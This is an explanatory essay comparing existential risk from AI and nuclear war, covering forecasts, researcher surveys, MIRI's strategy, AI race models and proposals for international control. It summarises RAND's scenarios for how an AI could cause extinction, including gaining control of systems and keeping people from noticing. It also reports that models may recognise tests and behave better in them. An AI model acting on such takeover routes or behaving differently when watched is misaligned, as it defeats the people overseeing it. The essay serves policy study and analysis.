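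In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 6 from all causes. The gap between his estimates for AI and nuclear war is much wider than the tournament's, partly because he also counted irreversible disasters that leave survivors, such as AI taking permanent control of the world. He described the figures as rough judgements that might be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

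### How the definition changes the ranking

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause the sudden death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, meaning that almost nobody would be left alive. On these estimates, which danger deserves more of a government's attention depends on which of the two outcomes it wants to prevent.

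Dividing each extinction figure by the matching catastrophe figure shows why. For nuclear weapons the result is about 2 per cent, so the superforecasters in effect expected nearly every nuclear catastrophe to stop short of extinction. For AI it is about 18 per cent. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough guide to what any individual believed. The specialists ranked AI first on both definitions, so the choice of definition matters less for them.

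Research on nuclear war supports the first of these figures. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Nearly three billion would still be alive. A nuclear war ends when the weapons run out or the governments stop firing, whereas an AI with a badly chosen goal might keep removing people in its way.

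### Could AI actually kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND tried in 2025 to work out how AI might do it. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and looked for one that would prove them wrong. Vermeer, a physical scientist, explained the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They examined three routes:

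- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, the explosions, fallout and cold would probably not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely spread.
- **Disease.** An engineered pathogen is a more plausible route. But one that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, so the AI would have to find the survivors or prevent them from recovering.
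- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. An AI that made and released enormous quantities could make the Earth uninhabitable, though it would need factories on a scale that is hard to hide.

In each case the AI would need to aim at extinction, gain control of important physical systems, get people to help it or keep them from noticing, and keep itself running after humans were gone. The researchers could not rule out extinction but thought it would be extremely difficult to bring about. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer wants stronger safety measures and planning, but not an end to AI research.

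The study is most useful as a challenge to the assumption that a clever enough AI could easily kill everyone. It is less convincing as an answer to MIRI, because it considers technologies that people already understand, and MIRI's main fear is an AI that invents new ones. Its requirement that the AI aim at extinction is also too strict if an indifferent AI could cause it. And extinction is harder to achieve than other catastrophes. By RAND's reasoning, an AI that launched the world's nuclear weapons would not exterminate humanity, but it could still kill more people than any event in history.

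Some harm would not count under either of the tournament's definitions. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. For decades military planners concentrated on the bomb's immediate effects. Scientists showed only in the 1980s that smoke and failed harvests might kill far more people than the explosions. Similarly, AI might do most of its damage through a series of failures in connected systems. The essay's examples are false information that destroys trust, algorithms that divide people politically, and fake media that weaken democracy. It warns that all-or-nothing thinking about AI could repeat a dangerous habit of the nuclear arms race.

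This is a good reason to look beyond sudden disasters. But the examples fall far short of billions of deaths, and the essay still needs to show how they would lead to deaths on that scale. Nuclear winter is also a strange model for gradual harm, because it would follow a war that had already destroyed many cities. The two views are compatible, since a society that AI had made worse at telling truth from falsehood would also be worse at noticing an AI escaping control.

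### What AI researchers think

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, who also studied Szilard's record for MIRI. The group ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It asks researchers about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 2,704 answers. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and a 10 per cent chance of an extremely good one. The average for an extremely bad outcome was higher, at 9 per cent, because a minority gave very large figures.

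Small changes in wording can produce large changes in the answers. In the 2023 survey, one group of researchers was asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and gave a median of 5 per cent. Another group was asked for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and gave a median of 10 per cent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Most researchers evidently had no settled number in mind.

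In a 2022 survey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers who work on language and computers whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36 per cent agreed. News reports often shortened this to a warning of "nuclear-level catastrophe". Those who agreed had said only that such an event was plausible, which someone could say of a 1 per cent chance. The question also did not specify whether the AI would be out of control or following a government's instructions.

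All these earlier surveys are out of date, because the best models of 2026 can do things that few respondents expected for decades. Recent surveys suggest that concern has grown, although they ask different questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a September poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk. Neither result gives a probability that can be compared with the figures for nuclear war.

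Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, The Jerusalem Post). Paul Christiano, who helped create the training method behind most chatbots, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, September 2026). These are informed opinions, but reporters have more reason to quote researchers who expect disaster than those who don't.

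### What the estimates rest on

Forecasters of nuclear war know what nuclear weapons do and roughly how many exist. They can also study occasions when a war nearly began, such as the incidents involving Petrov and Arkhipov. In 1979, American officers briefly believed a Soviet attack was under way because someone had loaded a training tape into a warning computer. In 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

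Even so, the probability of nuclear war is hard to estimate from history. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had the bomb since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. If the chance of one were 1 per cent each year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46 per cent. The record is therefore quite compatible with an annual risk of 1 per cent, which would make nuclear war by 2100 slightly more likely than not. It is also compatible with an annual risk of 0.1 per cent.

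AI has no record comparable to that of nuclear weapons, because no system has yet been able to take control from its makers. Estimates of the danger depend on arguments about what such a system would do and on extrapolation from present trends. Tests of existing models now add some direct evidence, but only about those models.

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its own models, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviews them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) judged the risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible", partly because people had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's next report, in August, raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

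METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. One difficulty is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and could behave better in them than elsewhere, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges.

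The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which deals with AI that speeds up AI research. METR again found that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

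These reviews are reassuring about the summer of 2026 but not about the rest of the century. If people are safe mainly because AI lacks certain abilities, they will become less safe as it gains them, unless the safeguards improve at least as fast. By contrast, governments have long had enough nuclear weapons to kill billions of people, and the uncertainty is about whether anyone will use them.

### Can the low estimates be trusted?

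The superforecasters' low figures for AI are now somewhat less credible. They made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced much faster than they expected. In July 2025, an AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the AI specialists had put it at 8.6 per cent.

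Later forecasts also tended to underestimate AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a problem on the level of the Riemann hypothesis until about 2054.

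Forecasters did better on a separate set of predictions about tests of AI ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that most of the median forecasts were close. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a score of 40 per cent and the best model scored 40.7. But they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points on Cybench, a test of computer hacking.

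An error about how fast AI is advancing affects some risk estimates much more than others. The chance of an AI catastrophe by a given date is the chance that dangerously capable AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 0.01 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. If they reached that figure because they thought such AI was decades away, their estimate could be too low by a factor of a hundred or more.

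Their figure for 2100 is less sensitive to timing. Someone who in 2022 saw a 90 per cent chance of dangerously capable AI by 2100, and a 2.13 per cent chance of catastrophe, must have thought that such AI would have about a 2.4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived. Becoming certain that it will arrive this decade would raise that person's overall estimate only to about 2.4 per cent.

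A 2023 follow-up to the tournament suggests that many sceptics did think this way. The institute brought together 11 people who worried about AI and 11 who did not to discuss their disagreement for several weeks. Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance of AI that could outperform people at most mental tasks by 2100. The worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. The sceptics expected society to adapt and thought an AI would find it hard to kill everyone. But over the next thousand years, they gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, not far below the worried group's 40 per cent.

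In the 2023 survey, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines could do every task better than people was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent.

Rapid progress can still make AI more dangerous, because a society that needs thirty years to adapt may have only five. The sceptics relied on society adapting, so recent progress should worry them more than the arithmetic alone suggests. But Todd found that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output yet, so high test scores do not immediately give AI power over the world. The tournament's low figures for the next few years are no longer credible. Those for 2100 are probably too low as well, but nobody can work out by how much from the forecasters' mistakes about mathematics and revenue.

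### How small a risk is small enough?

Even the low figures are high by engineering standards. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), Huw Price, who helped found the Cambridge centre, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough guide. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction from AI is 38,000 times as high. One figure is per flight and the other per century, but a more careful comparison would hardly close a gap of that size.

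Price also draws on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA's managers put the risk of disaster at about 1 in 100,000 for each launch, while its engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. The engineers were nearly right, since two of the 135 shuttle flights ended in disaster. This is a reason to listen to the people who know the machine best, although AI engineers disagree with each other far more than NASA's did.

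Price's argument about AI also applies to nuclear weapons, so a government that accepted it could not justify neglecting them. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074 per cent, which is more than 7,000 times Price's aviation standard. They thought a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people was over fifty times as likely as one that caused extinction.

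## Should the careful side build it first?

The oldest strategy for dealing with unfriendly AI is for people who understand the danger to build superintelligence before anyone careless does. MIRI pursued it for most of its first twenty years and then gave it up. The founders of the leading AI companies reasoned similarly, and some advisers in Washington now apply the idea to the United States and China. The strategy can work only if the careful side has a long enough lead to use part of it for safety work, and it makes sense only if a careless rival is close behind.

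### MIRI's plan for a friendly AI

At first the institute wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed to reach it through a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. After Yudkowsky realised that such an AI might not be moral, the institute still hoped to build it, but first had to work out how to make it friendly.

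In his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky gave a practical reason for the careful side to do the work itself. A political solution would need most of the world to cooperate, while a technical one might need only a small team with enough talent and money. He thought it far easier to raise $100 million than to bring about a worldwide political change. In 2011 he planned to attend a conference on general AI to make contacts for a future friendly-AI team, according to notes from Open Philanthropy (2011).

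He explained the plan more fully in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript of a meeting with three sceptical outsiders. He said civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope that MIRI could make a careless project's AI safe by handing over its results thirty years later, just before the project destroyed the world. He said the builders would have to take great care from the beginning, though they need not work in "MIRI's basement".

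His technical argument was that when an AI changes itself, a mistake in the part that controls the changes could permanently alter its purpose. Testing would help less than usual, because a superintelligence would face choices that never came up in the tests. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, compared building such an AI to writing autopilot software, which engineers design quite differently from ordinary programs.

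Muehlhauser also expected the fastest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge of machine learning". This seriously weakened the plan, because a careful team that avoided the fastest route would probably lose the race. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, one of the outsiders, thought developers could add safety later if they did enough safety research. Dario Amodei, another outsider, doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained parts nobody fully understood. AI did develop by the fast route, and Amodei now runs one of the companies that build it.

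In 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, called the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them. Szilard had tried to hide a discovery that could lead to a weapon. MIRI was hiding safety research, which Soares feared might also help people build more powerful AI.

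Soares could not tell in advance whether a new idea about alignment would resemble interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the possible error in a calculation, which makes the answer more trustworthy but doesn't make computers any faster. Probability theory can't recognise a photograph of a cat, but it helped researchers invent the programs that can. Soares also found that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to consider the dangers of each idea before saying it. But he expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit staff, raise money and get useful criticism.

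In December 2020 Soares reported that this research programme had "largely failed". MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the institute lost hope of anyone solving alignment in time, and that the public and politicians took the danger more seriously in 2023 than it had expected. Its main aim is now an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, and it has drafted a treaty to do this. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, says the objective is to convince major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI ...". If governments will not go that far yet, MIRI wants them to prepare the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

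This reverses Yudkowsky's 2008 judgement that a technical solution would be easier than a political one. Bourgon thinks political efforts are very unlikely to succeed but considers every other plan worse. One of his colleagues dissented, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to politics. MIRI does not oppose superintelligence itself, and Bourgon writes that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built one. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to find ways to make people more intelligent first and leave alignment to those people.

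### How the AI companies adopted the idea

The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. Elon Musk also invested, and he became alarmed when Google bought the company in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Altman asked whether his own investment firm should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". They launched OpenAI that December.

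OpenAI's founders knew they might be adding to a race. In their 2018 charter, they promised that OpenAI would stop competing with and start helping any other careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building general AI first. Three years later Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, and OpenAI has continued to compete with it. Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders.

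Each company began as a more careful alternative to an existing one and became another competitor. Their efforts also made others move faster. Google had kept its own chatbot from the public, but released one within four months of ChatGPT. The founders could answer that, without them, people who spent less on safety research would have advanced AI anyway. Nobody can check this, but MIRI's 2013 plan at least did not require anyone to sell the technology along the way.

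Competition has also weakened some of the companies' promises. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. *The AI Race*, an unsigned online essay, quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### Should AI be open?

OpenAI originally wanted to keep any one group from controlling AI by giving the technology to everybody. Altman expected that many AIs in the hands of mostly good people would restrain the few that criminals used. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that sharing AI would help against a tyrant but not against an AI that nobody could control.

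Alexander imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her work before the tests are complete, Dr. Amoral can download and run it, so the most careless person in the world decides when it is used. Alexander compared this to sending every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb from car parts, when a slight mistake would destroy a hemisphere.

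Alexander acknowledged that the argument assumes AI would go from modest ability to superintelligence very quickly and would be hard to control. He accepted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness could prevent a dangerous concentration of power. But he thought the world could survive a monopoly better than a disaster, since it had survived the years when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

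Someone sent the essay to Musk, and in January 2016 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to him that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. In 2023, OpenAI kept the design and weights of GPT-4 secret, citing safety and competition. Meta and several Chinese companies instead released the weights of powerful models for anyone to download.

Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely, and no company or government can cut off its users. They also let anyone remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. AI has so far improved over years rather than days, which favours openness. But the case for openness will weaken as models become more capable, because a mistaken release is permanent. Openness also works against the strategy of building AI first, since a leader that publishes its weights gives away its lead.

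### A model of the race

Three researchers at the Oxford institute and MIRI studied how competition affects safety in a simple mathematical model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
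- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* measures enmity: at 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

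Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

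With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of ½, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

If each team knows only its own ability, a team with ability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The higher of two random abilities between 0 and 1 averages ⅔, so the winner's safety level averages ⅓ and the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. If both teams know both abilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. The lead averages ⅓, so the chance of disaster is again 67 per cent.

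The same formulas give the chance of disaster in other races:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile teams (µ = 1, *e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two less hostile teams (µ = 1, *e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two hostile teams, skill matters more (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five hostile teams (µ = 1, *e* = 1) | 80% | 83% | 83% |

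The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other, and usually more dangerous when more teams compete. It is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that discovers a rival close behind. But extra teams reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

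The exact percentages mean little, since the model assumes that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The model also treats all teams alike, so it has no careful side. But one of the two hostile teams in the first row could commit to complete safety under the same rules. If abilities were unknown and the rival knew about the commitment, the rival's best choice would be a safety level of about 0.82. The careful team would lose two races out of three, but the chance of disaster would fall from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent, and the careful team's expected result would rise from 0.25 to 0.33.

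In this model, a team can make the world safer by being careful, even if it usually loses. But once its rival has relaxed, the careful team would gain by secretly cutting corners, so the rival needs a good reason to believe its promise to be careful. Kaplan's remark about competitors describes the opposite case, in which a company expects that its restraint won't change anyone else's behaviour.

Later work gives some reason for caution about the simple version of this argument. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which safety research can increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in that model too. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games in which people played companies and governments.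 The organisers found that races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. However, the players had no real countries to defend, and the organisers who reported these findings had also designed the game.

### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

The best-known argument for a national version of the strategy is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. He thought general AI was plausible by 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. He expected the American government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, much as it had with the atomic bomb, because private companies could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies.

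Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a long lead partly for safety. A lead of a year or two would let it slow down at the most dangerous moment and work on alignment, while a lead of a month or two would force it to keep going. The race model supports this part of the argument, since a leader that can see its rival can be only as careful as its lead allows. But this works only if the lead lasts, and even the Manhattan Project could not keep its secrets for long. A rival that feared losing might also try sabotage.

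In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" general AI (quoted in Gibbons). It suggested long government contracts for AI and data-centre companies and priority access to supplies. It offered little evidence that China was running such a programme.

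The closest thing to an official AI Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing the two in urgency and ambition. The mission uses AI to speed up scientific research, and its goals include better energy technology, new drugs and stronger national security. The Department of Energy is connecting its national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models that can design experiments, run simulations and make predictions.

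The mission does not aim to build superintelligence, and it does not merge the AI companies or put them under government control. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the participants. They signed memorandums of understanding, and some of the 24 had so far only expressed interest in taking part. The companies still compete to build more powerful models, regardless of the mission. It therefore resembles the Manhattan Project much more in its use of national laboratories than in its purpose.

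In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, in which the leading companies would share their plans and study dangerous models together in secure government facilities. The project would concentrate talent and money as the original did in the 1940s, but it would aim to control AI rather than to get it before an enemy. A rival would have less reason to fear it and might benefit from the results. However, MIRI's experience suggests that research on controlling AI may also help people make it more powerful.

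### Races that did not exist

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, thinks people who worry about AI could talk themselves into a race by mistake. His paper *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two occasions when brilliant, well-meaning Americans did so.

Szilard and many of his colleagues supported the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Germany decided against a major effort in June 1942. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the labour and materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, also could not promise that a nuclear explosion would leave the atmosphere intact. When Rotblat resigned in 1944 because Germany was not making a major effort to build a bomb, officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why.

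The other case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union might have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join the pension scheme because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect. A secret estimate in 1961 found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty.

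Belfield argues that both mistakes brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner, the bomb by perhaps a decade and large missile forces by about five years. Soviet leaders made a similar mistake in the 1970s. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, they assumed that the United States was secretly keeping its weapons, and they built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

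Belfield says AI researchers should find out whether a rival is really racing, be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy, and remember that a project cannot succeed if the experts refuse to join. The parallel with RAND is uncomfortably close in places. He has heard people in AI safety say that, like analysts at RAND, they see no point in saving for a pension.

The German case is a weaker example of bad judgement than the missile gap. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to support the project, given what they knew. Christian Ruhl, who later co-wrote a shorter version of the argument with him, pointed out that the opposite mistake could have left Hitler with the only bomb. A better criticism of the scientists is that nearly all of them stayed on the project after the German threat had gone.

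Another reader objected that Belfield had chosen cases that suited his conclusion. American officials had underestimated the Soviet bomb project, for example. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and did not claim that mistaken races were more common than missed ones. On that reading, his history is a good reason to collect evidence about China before starting a national project, but it can't be used to predict what the evidence will show.

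### How close is China?

In July 2022 Belfield and Ruhl thought the United States had little to fear yet. In their article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, they noted that America and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips and the most influential research, and that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay there, and did. Belfield and Ruhl also warned that AI progress is easy to fake, so a country might exhaust itself trying to match an achievement its rival had faked.

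The rivalry is harder to dismiss now, because anyone can download and test the best Chinese models. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released an early version of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. Such comparisons leave out models that companies keep for their own use, so the gap between the two countries' best systems could be wider or narrower than it appears.

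DeepSeek's success shows that Chinese companies are close competitors, but not that the Chinese government has a crash programme to build superintelligence. Whether such a programme exists matters less than it did for the bomb, because Chinese companies have commercial reasons to build better AI whatever their government intends. Germany had no reason to enrich uranium on a large scale unless it wanted a weapon or a reactor. According to Hatz, scholars generally avoid calling the whole AI competition an arms race because AI has uses throughout the economy.

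A gap this small is a good argument against the United States stopping alone for long, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to build first and use the lead for safety. A country four months ahead can spend at most about four months on extra precautions before its rival catches up, whereas Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of a year or two. Tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft might lengthen the lead. But MIRI spent about twenty years on alignment without solving it, so even the lead Aschenbrenner wanted might be too short.

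## Could AI be placed under international control?

Governments could probably control the most powerful AI while building it still takes thousands of specialised chips, but only if the United States and China both agreed. Proposals differ mainly in how much power they would give an international body. The mildest would send inspectors to AI companies, while the strongest would stop progress towards superintelligence everywhere and allow governments to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. The milder schemes would require less of governments but do less to prevent an unfriendly AI, because companies could keep building more capable systems.

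### Inspectors and standards

On 22 May 2023, eight days before the one-sentence statement on extinction, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. It calls for an international authority, "something like an IAEA", to oversee every AI project above a certain level of ability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely companies released their systems. Companies might follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then enforce them.

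The authority would not regulate smaller models or decide what an AI may say. Altman and his colleagues did not want to stop superintelligence, which they expected to bring enormous benefits. They thought stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

The IAEA is only a loose model for controlling AI. Its inspectors look for missing nuclear material, so they know what counts as a violation. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a system was safe, and OpenAI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe. The IAEA also cannot punish violations itself and instead reports them to the Security Council. Hatz notes that researchers who consider the agency as a model for AI often point to its difficulties with enforcement.

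The Millennium Project, a Washington think tank that connects futurists around the world, wants the United Nations to set up the agency. Its chief executive, Jerome Glenn, has worked in futures research for more than five decades. According to the University of Turku's *Millennium Project*, an announcement of the think tank's 2023 report, Glenn warned that without a UN convention on general AI and an agency to enforce it, superintelligence could emerge "beyond our control and not to our liking". Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* describes a convention with one part for AI that does specific tasks and another for general AI.

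Mindplex also reports that, in a study of ways to govern AI, the system that did best had many kinds of participants, with people and AI sharing the work. That is a strange choice for a body meant to guard against unfriendly AI, since the regulators would depend on the kind of system they were regulating.

Glenn has had a hearing at the UN. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former presidents of that body, asked him to lead an expert panel, whose members included Yoshua Bengio. The Millennium Project lists what Glenn now wants:

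- a session of the General Assembly devoted to general AI;
- an observatory to follow progress and give early warnings;
- a system for certifying AI as safe and trustworthy;
- a UN framework convention;
- a study of whether a UN agency would be feasible.

These steps are modest, because a framework convention usually states general aims and leaves binding limits to later agreements, as the UN's 1992 convention on climate change did, and the former presidents cannot commit any government. In January 2026, *Work must begin today on forging international agreements* (Glenn, 2026) still called on governments to start.

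### Trading access for restraint

Other proposals would reward countries for accepting limits. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked on policy at OpenAI, proposed "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's offer to share peaceful nuclear technology. As Hatz describes it, member countries would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and together keeping chips and other essential supplies from countries that do not join.

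The threat of exclusion has some force because a few companies in the United States and allied countries dominate the supply of advanced chips. It works best on countries that could not make such chips themselves. China is the most important country to include, but restrictions give it a strong reason to build its own supply. Countries might also turn technology shared under O'Keefe's plan to military use, as India did under Eisenhower's programme.

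In the same year, Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed an arrangement they call "NPT+". It would let only a limited number of countries have the most advanced AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear weapons. Those countries would also accept rules on how they used it and share the benefits with everyone else. Hatz notes that a club of advanced countries could widen global inequality, a criticism people also make of the nuclear treaty.

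Countries without advanced AI would also have to trust that they would keep receiving the benefits, and a recent case gives them reason to hesitate. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, reports that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos, and that Anthropic had to disable both. A government that had given up its own AI in return for access to these models would have abruptly lost that access.

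### One laboratory for the world

Emery-Xu and colleagues also revived the idea behind the Acheson-Lilienthal report, that an international body should run the dangerous work itself. The best-known version for AI is the Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in October 2023. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would ban such work everywhere else, pay for the laboratory together and share what it produced. Companies could still build AI for narrow purposes. The three did not try to work out how to persuade governments to accept the plan.

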